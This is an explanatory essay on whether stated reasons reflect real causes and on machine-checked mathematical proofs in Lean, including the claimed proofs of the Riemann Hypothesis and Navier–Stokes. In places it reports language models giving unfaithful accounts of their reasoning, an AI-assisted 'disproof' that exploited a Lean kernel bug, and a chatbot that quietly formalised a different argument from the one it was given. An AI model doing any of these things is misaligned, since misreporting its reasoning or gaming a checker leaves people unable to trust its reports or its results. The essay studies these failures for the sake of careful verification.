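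### People who give reasons that did not operate

People's explanations of themselves have a similar weakness. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of it in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of shoppers picked the pair on the far right and 12 per cent the pair on the far left. They explained their choices by the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have affected their choice.

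This resembles a hint test in which position is the hint. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer their reasons from common beliefs about why people choose things, and noted that observers tend to give the same reasons. Mayne and colleagues' finding fits this pattern: when they swapped model explanations, the swapped ones were nearly as useful as the originals.

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give the person the rejected photograph, then asked the person to explain the choice. Most people didn't notice the switch. They readily explained why they preferred the face in front of them, and some cited details, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen didn't have. Researchers call this choice blindness.

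The stocking study is less clear-cut than it looks. If position had no effect, each pair would get about 25 per cent of the choices, so at most a minority of those who picked the right-hand pair did so because of its position, and nobody can tell which ones. Position may also have made the last pair seem softer, in which case "it felt softer" would be true but incomplete. The photograph experiment avoids these problems, because a detail missing from the chosen face can't have been a reason for choosing it.

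Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, suggests that language models do something structurally similar to confabulation, in which people sincerely give false reasons for what they did. The comparison supports the modest conclusion that one unfaithful explanation doesn't show that a system has no reasons at all, just as it wouldn't show that of a person. It may also seem unfair to demand faithful explanations from machines when people can't always give them, but the comparison doesn't establish that much.

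But it doesn't follow that a machine's stated reasons deserve as much trust as a person's. People have long experience of when other people's explanations mislead, but much less of when machines' explanations do. A person who cites a principle can expect others to hold them to it later, whereas GPT-5.2 dropped its principle when the men and women were swapped. Neither Young nor Mayne and colleagues ran their tests on people, so their results can't show whether people's or machines' explanations are less faithful.

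The standard for people isn't always lenient either. Medicine tests drugs in blinded trials because a doctor's sincere account of why a patient recovered is weak evidence. Strict tests are also easier to run on machines than on people. A researcher can ask a model the same question with and without the hint, whereas a shopper sent back to the row of stockings would remember the first visit.

### When an unfaithful account does harm

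If people can check a result independently, as they can with the keypad algebra or a proof, a false account of how the machine found it does little harm. It would mislead only someone trying to judge what else the machine could get right.

The situation is different when the stated reasons are the main evidence. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is as likely as not to have heart disease and mentions this to a diagnostic system, which agrees and cites a flat segment in the patient's heart trace. Suppose also that the system, judging independently, gives a positive answer for 90 per cent of patients who have the disease and 10 per cent of those who don't. Out of 100 patients like this one, 50 would have the disease, and the system would correctly identify 45 of them and wrongly flag 5 healthy patients. Its agreement should then raise the doctor's confidence from 50 to 90 per cent.

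If the system is only echoing the doctor's suspicion, it will agree about all 100 patients, and the doctor should stay at 50 per cent. The explanation could be word for word the same in both cases. Models in Young's experiment often failed to acknowledge this kind of influence.

The cited reason may still be useful, because the doctor can look at the heart trace, see whether the segment is flat, and judge how much it matters, whatever led the system to mention it. But the doctor can't treat the system's agreement as a second opinion or assume that it mentioned everything that affected its answer.

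Forecasts leave even less to check. If a system predicts that inflation will fall and cites slowing wages, an economist can check the claim about wages but not yet the prediction. The system may have weighed the wage data, or it may have repeated a figure from the user's question. Until the outcome is known, a reader who has no record of the system's earlier forecasts can judge the prediction by little except the reasons it gives.

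Even success doesn't confirm the reason a system gives for it. Chacón Sartori gave a language model two engineering tasks in which it had to propose a change and say why it would work. One was to speed up programs by adjusting the instructions to a compiler, the software that translates programs into machine code. The other was to improve a neural network's training by adjusting settings such as the size of each update to the weights.

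| Task | Changes that helped | Stated causes that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Improving a network's training | 60% | 90% |

In one compiler case, the model proposed a change to reduce cache misses, which occur when a processor can't find data in its fast memory. The program got up to 1.3 per cent faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2 per cent. In the training task, the model correctly attributed unstable results to a recent change of training method. It then proposed a limit on the size of the updates, and the network's error rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

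Chacón Sartori attributes the contrast to what the model could observe. A network's error is directly visible during training, while a processor's measurements give only indirect clues about its internal workings. The tasks also differ in other ways, including the number of available changes and the amount of established advice in the training text, and Chacón Sartori acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. The scoring is approximate, since a measurement can move in the predicted direction by coincidence. The two tasks show that good explanations and good actions can each occur without the other, but two are too few to show how often this happens.

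In the compiler result, the model was wrong about why the program ran faster, but it may really have chosen the change because of its theory about cache misses, so this result also isn't strictly about faithfulness. Some eighteenth-century physicians prescribed lemons for scurvy because they believed the acidity cured it. That was their real reason, but it didn't explain the cure, and it led them to prescribe diluted sulphuric acid as well, which didn't help. An engineer who accepted the cache explanation could similarly spend the next week reducing cache misses that had nothing to do with the improvement.

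## Machine proofs that computers can check and people cannot read

Mathematicians don't usually need to know how an author found a proof, because they can check the steps themselves. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, of the University of Illinois, announced a proof of the Four Colour Theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Nobody could check every step of this proof themselves, because part of it consisted of more than a thousand hours of computer calculation.

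### The Four Colour Theorem

Appel and Haken supposed that some map needs five colours, and considered such a map with as few regions as possible. If one of its regions had only three neighbours, someone could merge it into a neighbour, colour the smaller map with four colours, and then restore the region. Its neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving a fourth for the region, so the map wouldn't need five. The smallest five-colour map therefore can't contain a region with only three neighbours.

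Every map has a region with at most five neighbours, so the theorem would follow if similar arguments ruled out regions with four and with five. Alfred Kempe published arguments for both in 1879. Mathematicians accepted them for eleven years, until Percy Heawood showed that the five-neighbour argument failed. Appel and Haken replaced the single five-neighbour region with a list of well over a thousand clusters of regions. They showed that a smallest five-colour map would have to contain at least one of these clusters, and used a program to rule them out one at a time.

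In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting this result changes the concept of proof. He thought a proof had to be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through all of it and see that it works. Nobody had done that for the clusters. Mathematicians accepted that part of the proof because they had good reason to think the program and the machine had worked properly, much as a physicist trusts an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that if the theorem counts as known, some mathematical knowledge rests partly on experiment.

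Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians with one great genius, Simon. After years of proving theorems that the others can follow, Simon starts announcing results that are too hard for them, and they begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have better evidence about how computers work.

Paul Teller replied that surveying is how people check whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. Kempe's argument supports his view, since anyone could survey it, and for eleven years those who did mistook it for a proof.

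Tyler Burge went further in 1998 and denied that the knowledge has to be empirical. A mathematician working through a long proof by hand relies on memory and on reading their own notes correctly, but nobody concludes that their knowledge of the theorem is therefore empirical. In Burge's view, the senses give the mathematician access to the reasoning without being part of its justification, and the same can be true of reading a printout. People are entitled to accept what a rational source presents as true unless they have reason to doubt it, and a computer can be such a source. Their knowledge of the theorem can then be a priori, meaning that its justification doesn't depend on observation.

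In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey accept that Appel and Haken gained a priori knowledge of the four color theorem from their program, because it automated steps that mathematicians could have taken themselves. They don't think this extends to neural networks, since nobody can tell whether the calculation inside one amounts to mathematical reasoning. They propose attaching a transparent program that checks proofs the way people do. If the checker accepts the network's output, people can know the theorem, even if the network is entirely opaque and the proof is too long for anyone to survey.

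A reader who agrees with Tymoczko can accept most of this. Whether or not the knowledge counts as a priori, the checker provides the grounds for it, and nobody has to know how the prover works.

By then, human referees had already failed to settle whether one important proof was correct. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. After four years, twelve referees would say only that they were 99 per cent certain of the proof, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Hales started a project to have a computer check the whole proof, and finished it in 2014. Georges Gonthier had already verified the Four Colour Theorem by computer in 2004, using a program called Coq, according to *The rise of formalism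 in mathematics* by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London.

### How Lean checks a proof

Gonthier and Hales produced formal proofs, which are written in a logical language so exact that a program can check every step. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a person could in theory check the steps by hand, but that there are far too many of them.

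Most of the recent machine proofs use Lean, a programming language and proof checker. The algebra for the keypad numbers, where the three digits are a, a + d and a + 2d, fits into a few lines of it:

```
theorem keypad (a d : ℤ) :
    37 ∣ 100000*a + 10000*(a + d) + 1000*(a + 2*d)
         + 100*(a + 2*d) + 10*(a + d) + a :=
  ⟨33 * (91*a + 10*d), by ring⟩
```

Everything before := is the statement that 37 divides the number for all whole numbers a and d. Its meaning depends on definitions stored elsewhere. In Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, "37 divides n" means that some whole number c makes n equal to 37 × c. The last line, the proof, gives c as 33(91a + 10d), and the instruction "by ring" tells Lean to confirm the equation with the ordinary rules of algebra. If someone changed the 33 to 34, Lean would reject the proof.

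Lean checks a proof in two stages. A large program, the elaborator, expands the short proof text into a complete argument in a minimal language that spells out every use of every rule. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks that argument step by step. A bug in the elaborator may produce a bad argument, but the kernel should reject it. People who rely on Lean therefore have to trust the kernel but can worry less about the rest.

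The argument must end in axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Roughly, the three standard axioms allow a proof to treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, to pick an element from any collection that isn't empty, and to treat related objects as one. Users can add more axioms, including the theorem they are trying to prove, so Lean has a command that lists every axiom a proof depends on.

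### Four questions about a proof that Lean accepts

On 12 November 2026 Buzzard published a guide to claims that Lean has checked a theorem, on his blog Xena, under the title *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He thinks people should ask four questions, especially when an AI system wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile, so that Lean gets through all of it without errors?
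3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

A formal statement of a theorem can look right and be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that covers all natural numbers. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it because it is well formed, although it cannot be proved.

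An expert can spot that mistake in seconds. But other statements may depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the code proves it. That makes sense, since a slip in a definition will usually make a true theorem false and therefore unprovable. This evidence is weaker against slips that make the theorem easier to prove.

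Compiling is simple in principle, but it can take a lot of hardware. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own machine ran out of memory, and he declined to comment on the proof until the company lent him a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Even code that compiles may prove something other than what its title suggests, for instance if it contains an unnoticed change to a definition. Comparator, a program that Lean's developers launched in June 2026, guards against this. It takes a separate file containing only the intended statement and tests whether the submitted code proves exactly that statement.

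Concern about bugs in proof checkers is also justified. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted. It exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel, as Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction, from which anyone could have derived any theorem. The developers had a fix one hour after his report.

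The usual protection against such bugs is a second kernel written by a different programmer. But a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent kernel, had also accepted the Collatz disproof, because of an unrelated bug. De Moura points out that getting the disproof past both kernels took two distinct bugs, and that an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. If two kernels each fail on one proof in a thousand, both will fail on one in a million only if their failures are independent. Nobody can assume that when the prover is a capable system that may be searching for whatever the checkers accept.

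### The Riemann Hypothesis

The zeta function begins as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to nearly all complex numbers s. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann Hypothesis states that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how far the number of primes below x can differ from a standard estimate. If the hypothesis is true, then for x equal to a trillion the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million, out of about 37.6 billion primes.

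On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released his proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with a four-page note and no conventional paper. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he made the discovery late on 15 November and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. Many reports mention 250,000 pages of written argument, but that figure may be unreliable, because International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge apologised for a joke about it. The Lean code alone would take more than 23 years to read at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, 250 days a year.

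Buzzard's first question was unusually easy to answer for this proof. Mathlib already had a formal statement, which experts in number theory had examined, so Alpöge didn't write one. In words, the statement is that if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because zeta has no value there, while every function in Lean must have a value everywhere.

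Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) started checking the code the same day and published the results. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Sutherland lists these among others:

| Check | Result | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors | Missing or broken steps |
| List the axioms | Only the three standard ones | An extra assumption |
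| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copy | Identical | A changed definition |
| Put every file through the kernel again | No rejections | Code that got round the kernel the first time |
| Run nanoda on the full proof | Accepted after about 28 minutes | A bug in Lean's own kernel |
| Run con-leche, another checker, on the full proof | Accepted after about 3 minutes | A bug in Lean's own kernel |
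| Compare the theorems with separately written statements | All five match | A proof of something else |

Sutherland used Claude Code, an Anthropic product, to run these checks. This is less of a concern because the result doesn't depend on one person's log. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified on 21 November that the proof satisfies all four of Buzzard's criteria, and expressed "full confidence" in it. They also reported that con-leche and a related checker come with formal proofs that neither checker can accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is consistent. Such proofs address the July bug better than any number of extra kernels without them.

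A few runs took longer. On 22 November Sutherland was still waiting for Lean's standard kernel to finish checking the exported proof, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), an article on the Russian site ixbt.com. The joint statement had already listed that kernel among the checkers that accepted the export, so someone else's run had presumably already finished.

Headlines often credit Alpöge with proving the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis, but that name covers several statements of different strength. The version in the code concerns Dirichlet L-functions, which are sums like zeta but with repeating coefficients. For example, 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + … helps mathematicians compare the primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4 with those that leave remainder 3. The code proves the analogue of the Riemann Hypothesis for all Dirichlet L-functions, but broader versions also include other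 functions, such as the L-functions of elliptic curves. The joint statement certifies only the original Riemann Hypothesis by name, so the published evidence for the Dirichlet version is mainly Sutherland's log.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the Riemann Hypothesis and for each of six other "Millennium" problems, has not recognised the solution. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) sets out. In a statement of 4 December, *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance". It added that the road from there to the required "rigorous human understanding" would be arduous. The institute admits that it wrote the rules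 when formal verification was much less developed, but it stands by their principles, which it says concern both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding. Its president, Martin Bridson, said of the prize that "we haven't decided", according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a readable 940-page draft proof of the same result, a year earlier than planned. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found in it with the help of AI models (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Masullo's draft meets Tymoczko's condition far better than Alpöge's code does, but for now it is much weaker evidence that the hypothesis is true.

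### Two proofs about fluids

OpenAI had released both a paper and Lean code when it announced a solution to another Millennium problem on 8 September 2026. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. The question is whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's system concluded that it can. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours.

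OpenAI claimed to have proved statements C and D, the two of the institute's four versions of the problem that allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result, without such a force. Torres reports that the mathematician Terence Tao described their written proof as readable but incomplete.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean code does not show that the company's paper is correct. They start with a school exercise. The claim, which is true, is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave the chatbot GPT-6 Astra a bad proof, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the expression is 1. When they asked for this argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors,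 (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof that compiled, even though the argument it was supposed to represent was wrong.

Their main example from the Navier–Stokes paper is Lemma 8.6. It concerns smooth functions F on a square whose opposite edges are joined, so that a point leaving on the right comes back on the left. Each F has average zero. Let N stand for taking the rate of change in the direction (√2 − 1, 1). The lemma is about undoing N, that is, finding the function N⁻¹F whose rate of change in that direction is F. Write ‖F‖ᵣ for the largest size that F or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The two versions are then

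paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

where Cₘ and Kₘ don't depend on F. To control m derivatives of the answer, the paper needs four more derivatives of F, and the Lean code needs five.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. F is a sum of waves, each labelled by two whole numbers, k = (k₁, k₂), that count its cycles across the square in each direction. Apart from a constant factor, undoing N divides wave k by (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. Because √2 is irrational, this divisor is zero only when k₁ and k₂ are both zero, but it can be very small. For k = (12, −5) it is about −0.029, so the wave becomes about 34 times stronger. The paper uses the fact that the factor by which a wave is strengthened grows no faster than a constant times 1 + |k|, where |k| is the length of k.

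The rest is counting powers of 1 + |k|:

- taking m derivatives of the answer multiplies wave k by up to m powers
- undoing N costs one more
- if F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, wave k starts out smaller by m + 4 powers

With four extra derivatives, wave k contributes at most a constant times (1 + |k|)⁻³. The number of waves with |k| close to r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × 1/r³ = 1/r², which is finite. With only three, it would behave like the sum of 1/r, which is infinite, so this method requires at least four. The Lean proof uses five, which makes the terms shrink like (1 + |k|)⁻⁴, faster than a finite sum requires.

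The paper's version implies the Lean version, because ‖F‖ₘ₊₅ is never smaller than ‖F‖ₘ₊₄, but the reverse doesn't hold. For a wave with 100 cycles across the square, each extra derivative multiplies the size by about 628, so the Lean bound can be far looser. The counting above suggests that the paper's stronger estimate is correct, but the Lean code doesn't prove it, so readers have to rely on the counting argument.

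Bastounis and colleagues also found that the Lean code gives a different bound on the fluid's pressure from the one in OpenAI's paper, and derives it differently. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. They argue that no program could reliably translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This would rule out a method that works for all texts, but people can still check a particular translation, as the three of them did.

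OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen himself thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, so the reply is plausible, but accepting it means accepting the main criticism. If there are two proofs, Lean has checked the one that hardly anybody reads, and the paper needs referees like any other.

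### Seven hundred papers and a withheld proof

In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once, most of them with less support than the Navier–Stokes proof. Buzzard counts 722 papers, Understanding AI gives 706 results, and Torres cites a *Quanta Magazine* report of 377. The figures probably count different things. The first two are close enough that they could come from nearly the same list, counted under slightly different rules. The figure of 377 makes sense if several papers can belong to one result, though none of these sources explains its method.

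About 45 per cent of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, which leaves roughly 400 with none. Buzzard also refers to 290 theorems with code, fewer than the 325 or so papers that his percentage implies, so he too may be switching between counting papers and counting theorems. For about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI described the code as accompanying the papers and never said that it proved every main theorem, so a reader who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "verified" would have misread the description.

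OpenAI has since retracted three of the 400 papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code. Nobody has read all the others, so three in 400 can't be taken as the error rate.

Outsiders have even less evidence for OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. The Millennium problem requires a proof that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has positive mass. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved existence. Hindustan Times reports that the proof has 1,147 pages and that OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. That is a reasonable way to avoid an embarrassing mistake, but until then other people have only the company's word.

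### What acceptance by a checker establishes

When several sound checkers accept a proof of the right statement, people have excellent grounds for believing that the theorem follows from Lean's axioms. The remaining risks are an error shared by all the checkers, a fault in the computers, and a contradiction in the axioms. Mathematicians live with the last risk anyway, since Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. Each of these risks is surely smaller than the chance that a few tired referees all miss a gap in a proof of even moderate length.

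Mathematicians can also use the result. They have written hundreds of papers and books about what would follow if the Riemann Hypothesis were true. Those conclusions are now proved, even though the people who rely on them can't follow the proof of the hypothesis.

But Lean gives the same result for every valid proof. It would accept both the algebra and sixteen separate divisions for the keypad numbers, and its output wouldn't show which of the two explains why the numbers are all divisible by 37. It also doesn't record how a system found a proof, or which parts of 17 million lines contain new ideas and which are routine.

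A Lean proof can now come before the explanation. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) compares this use of Lean to a time-stamp that lets mathematicians claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others can follow. The write-up of the Riemann Hypothesis proof has begun with a draft by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, which explains methods used in the proof. Lean has certified Alpöge's code but not Rubinstein's draft, so any mistake in the draft will have to be found by a human reader.

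## What an explanation adds to a proof known to be correct

Mathematicians often publish new proofs of theorems that nobody doubts. This would be a waste of effort if proofs served only to establish that theorems are true. In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) takes this practice as a sign that mathematicians want something more from a proof, and compares two proofs of the same theorem to show what that might be.

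### Two proofs about sums of squares

The numbers 5 and 13 are each a sum of two squares, since 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2². So is their product, 65, which is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². Diophantus noted this example in antiquity, and the product of two such numbers is always another one. School algebra is enough to prove it. If x = a² + b² and y = c² + d², then

xy = a²c² + b²d² + a²d² + b²c²

= (a²c² − 2abcd + b²d²) + (a²d² + 2abcd + b²c²)

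= (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Every step is easy to check. But the second line subtracts 2abcd and adds it back, and nothing in the proof indicates why anyone would think of doing that. Avigad thinks the proof leaves the result mysterious.

The other proof uses Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. The square of −i is also −1, and arithmetic can't tell i and −i apart, so swapping them throughout a correct calculation gives another correct calculation. The swap turns a + bi into its conjugate, a − bi. A number times its conjugate is its norm:

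N(a + bi) = (a + bi)(a − bi) = a² + b²

So the sums of two squares are exactly the norms. Because of the swap, the conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates, so N(αβ) = N(α)N(β). A product of two norms is therefore a norm, which is the theorem.

This also explains the two ways of writing 65 as a sum of two squares. Multiplying 2 + i by 3 + 2i gives 4 + 7i, so 65 = 4² + 7². Replacing 3 + 2i with its conjugate, 3 − 2i, doesn't change its norm, but the product becomes 8 − i, so 65 = 8² + 1².

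Avigad reports that the Gaussian proof gives even experts a warm feeling. But feelings of insight can mislead, so philosophers have looked for a property of the proofs themselves that makes one explanatory and the other not.

### Three theories of explanatory proof

Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof relies on a characterising property, one that distinguishes something in the theorem from other members of its family. The reader must be able to see that the result depends on this property. If someone substitutes another member of the family, the theorem should fail or change in a way that the proof makes clear.

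In the Gaussian proof, the property could be that i is a square root of −1. Replacing i with a square root of −2 changes the norm to a² + 2b², and the same argument then gives a new theorem, that the product of two numbers of this form also has this form. For example, 3 = 1² + 2 × 1² and 11 = 3² + 2 × 1², and their product, 33, is 1² + 2 × 4².

Unfortunately for Steiner, the school algebra can vary too:

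(a² + nb²)(c² + nd²) = (ac − nbd)² + n(ad + bc)²

This is the original theorem when n = 1 and the new one when n = 2, so the test doesn't clearly separate the two proofs. Steiner could reply that no characterising property appears in the algebra. But then the test depends almost entirely on which properties count as characterising, and his definition doesn't settle which family to compare an object with.

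Philip Kitcher thought whether a proof explains depends on the rest of mathematics. In his view, a proof is explanatory if it belongs to the collection of arguments that best unifies what mathematicians accept, which is the collection that derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns of argument. The patterns have to be strict, which excludes tricks like assuming whatever one wants to prove. The Gaussian proof does well by this standard because proofs in many other number systems use norms in a similar way.

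Alfred Tarski's procedure for the algebra of real numbers is a problem for this view. It mechanically decides the truth of every statement that uses only addition, multiplication, order and basic logic. A single strict pattern yields a huge number of theorems, but Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu pointed out that mathematicians in the field don't regard the resulting proofs as explanatory. An AI system that proved everything by one uniform search would raise the same problem.

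A historical case in Avigad's chapter also suggests that understanding involves more than wide application. In 1882 Richard Dedekind and Heinrich Weber extended an algebraic notion, the ideal, from certain numbers to functions. Dedekind evidently felt that the notion had improved his understanding of those numbers before anyone applied it elsewhere.

Marc Lange, who discussed the keypad numbers, argues that a proof explains a result if it derives what people find striking about the result from a similar feature of the set-up. One of his examples is that when an equation such as x² − 4x + 13 = 0 has only real coefficients, any solutions involving i come in conjugate pairs, in this case 2 + 3i and 2 − 3i. Solving the equation confirms this but doesn't explain it. The explanation is that this symmetry in the solutions comes from a symmetry in the equation. Swapping i and −i leaves the coefficients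 unchanged, so it must turn solutions into solutions.

People find different features striking, though, and a result with no striking feature has no explanatory proof on this account. Lange accepts that, and thinks it makes no sense to ask why a result holds until some feature of it stands out. The drawback is that two readers can disagree about whether a proof explains something without either being wrong about the mathematics.

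The striking feature of the Riemann Hypothesis is that all the zeros it concerns lie on one line. The zeta function has a symmetry about that line, which seems to be what Lange would want, but the symmetry only guarantees that a zero on one side has a mirror image on the other. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function with the same kind of symmetry and with zeros off the line. Unlike zeta, their function isn't a product with one factor for each prime. Mathematicians have therefore known for decades that an explanation can't rest on the symmetry alone, and someone reading Levent Alpöge's 17 million lines would want to find out where the argument uses the primes.

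### Verifying the steps and seeing the plan

A reader can also fail to understand the proof itself. Henri Poincaré wrote in 1908 that some people are satisfied once they have checked every step, but most also want to know why the steps are "linked together in one order rather than in another". The unexplained 2abcd is a small example of what bothers this second group.

Hamami and Morris (2024), in *Understanding in mathematics*, turn this into an exact condition. They hold that a person understands a proof if and only if they have been able to rationally reconstruct the plan behind it. A plan is a tree of intentions. At the top is the intention to show the theorem, and each intention to show something branches into more specific ones, until only single inferences remain. For the Gaussian proof, the top of the tree would be:

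- To show that xy is a sum of two squares:
  1. Show that sums of two squares are the norms of Gaussian integers.
  2. Show that the norm of a product is the product of the norms.
  3. Infer that xy is a norm, and so a sum of two squares.

Besides recovering this tree, the reader must be able to reproduce the reasoning that leads from each goal to its subgoals. For example, one good reason to use i in a proof about whole numbers is that a² + b² has no factors in ordinary algebra but splits into (a + bi)(a − bi) with i, and expressions are easier to handle once they are factored.

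Lean code already contains much of the tree. Each lemma's conclusion is stated, and a program can list the lemmas it depends on. The code doesn't have to include any reason for choosing those lemmas, so the other half of the task, explaining that choice, may remain even after someone has mapped the whole proof.

Understanding a proof's plan doesn't guarantee an explanation of the theorem, either. The plan for the sixteen keypad divisions is to try every case, which is easy to understand but doesn't explain the result. The proof of the Four Colour Theorem is similar on a larger scale. Students can learn how Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used their list of clusters, but may still wonder why every cluster on it happened to work.

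### What understanding is good for

The Fields medallist William Thurston thought that disputes over computer proofs were about understanding. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) recounts how his 1994 essay replaced the question of how mathematicians prove theorems with the question of how they advance human understanding of mathematics. Thomas Tymoczko had treated the Four Colour proof as a problem about what counts as knowledge. Thurston thought that few people had really doubted the theorem or the proof, and that critics objected because they still wanted to understand it. He compared these critics to people new to computers who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they have no use for the list.

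Avigad tries to make the goal less vague by treating understanding as a set of abilities to think and reason mathematically, including the ability to discover, check and communicate results. For instance, number theorists say that Bernhard Riemann's work on the zeta function enabled Jacques Hadamard and Charles de la Vallée Poussin in 1896 to prove the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out. Riemann hadn't proved the theorem himself, but his work gave others a way to reason about it.

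Understanding also helps people check proofs. An ordinary proof leaves out most of its logical steps, and a single error in the full formal version would invalidate it. Mathematicians can still judge ordinary proofs fairly well, and Avigad's explanation is that they understand the proofs.

He deliberately leaves open who or what has these abilities. It could be a student, a neural network or a whole community. On his account, a machine could therefore understand a theorem even if the people who use it do not. Thurston's goal was human understanding, so progress by machines would count towards that goal only if people came to understand some of it.

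In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2024) conclude from a similar view that generating correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics. A correct proof may establish something trivial, or something about structures unconnected to the rest of mathematics. They also think much of a proof's value comes from the work of producing it, such as finding good definitions and developing techniques. They discuss Yehuda Rav's thought experiment about an oracle that could determine whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought the oracle would doom mathematics, because people develop new methods and concepts while looking for proofs.

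Weatherall and Wolfson argue that a proof can be valuable without being correct. Alfred Kempe's faulty proof of the Four Colour Theorem is an example. Percy Heawood, who found the error, used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are enough for any map, and Appel and Haken built on the same approach almost a century later.

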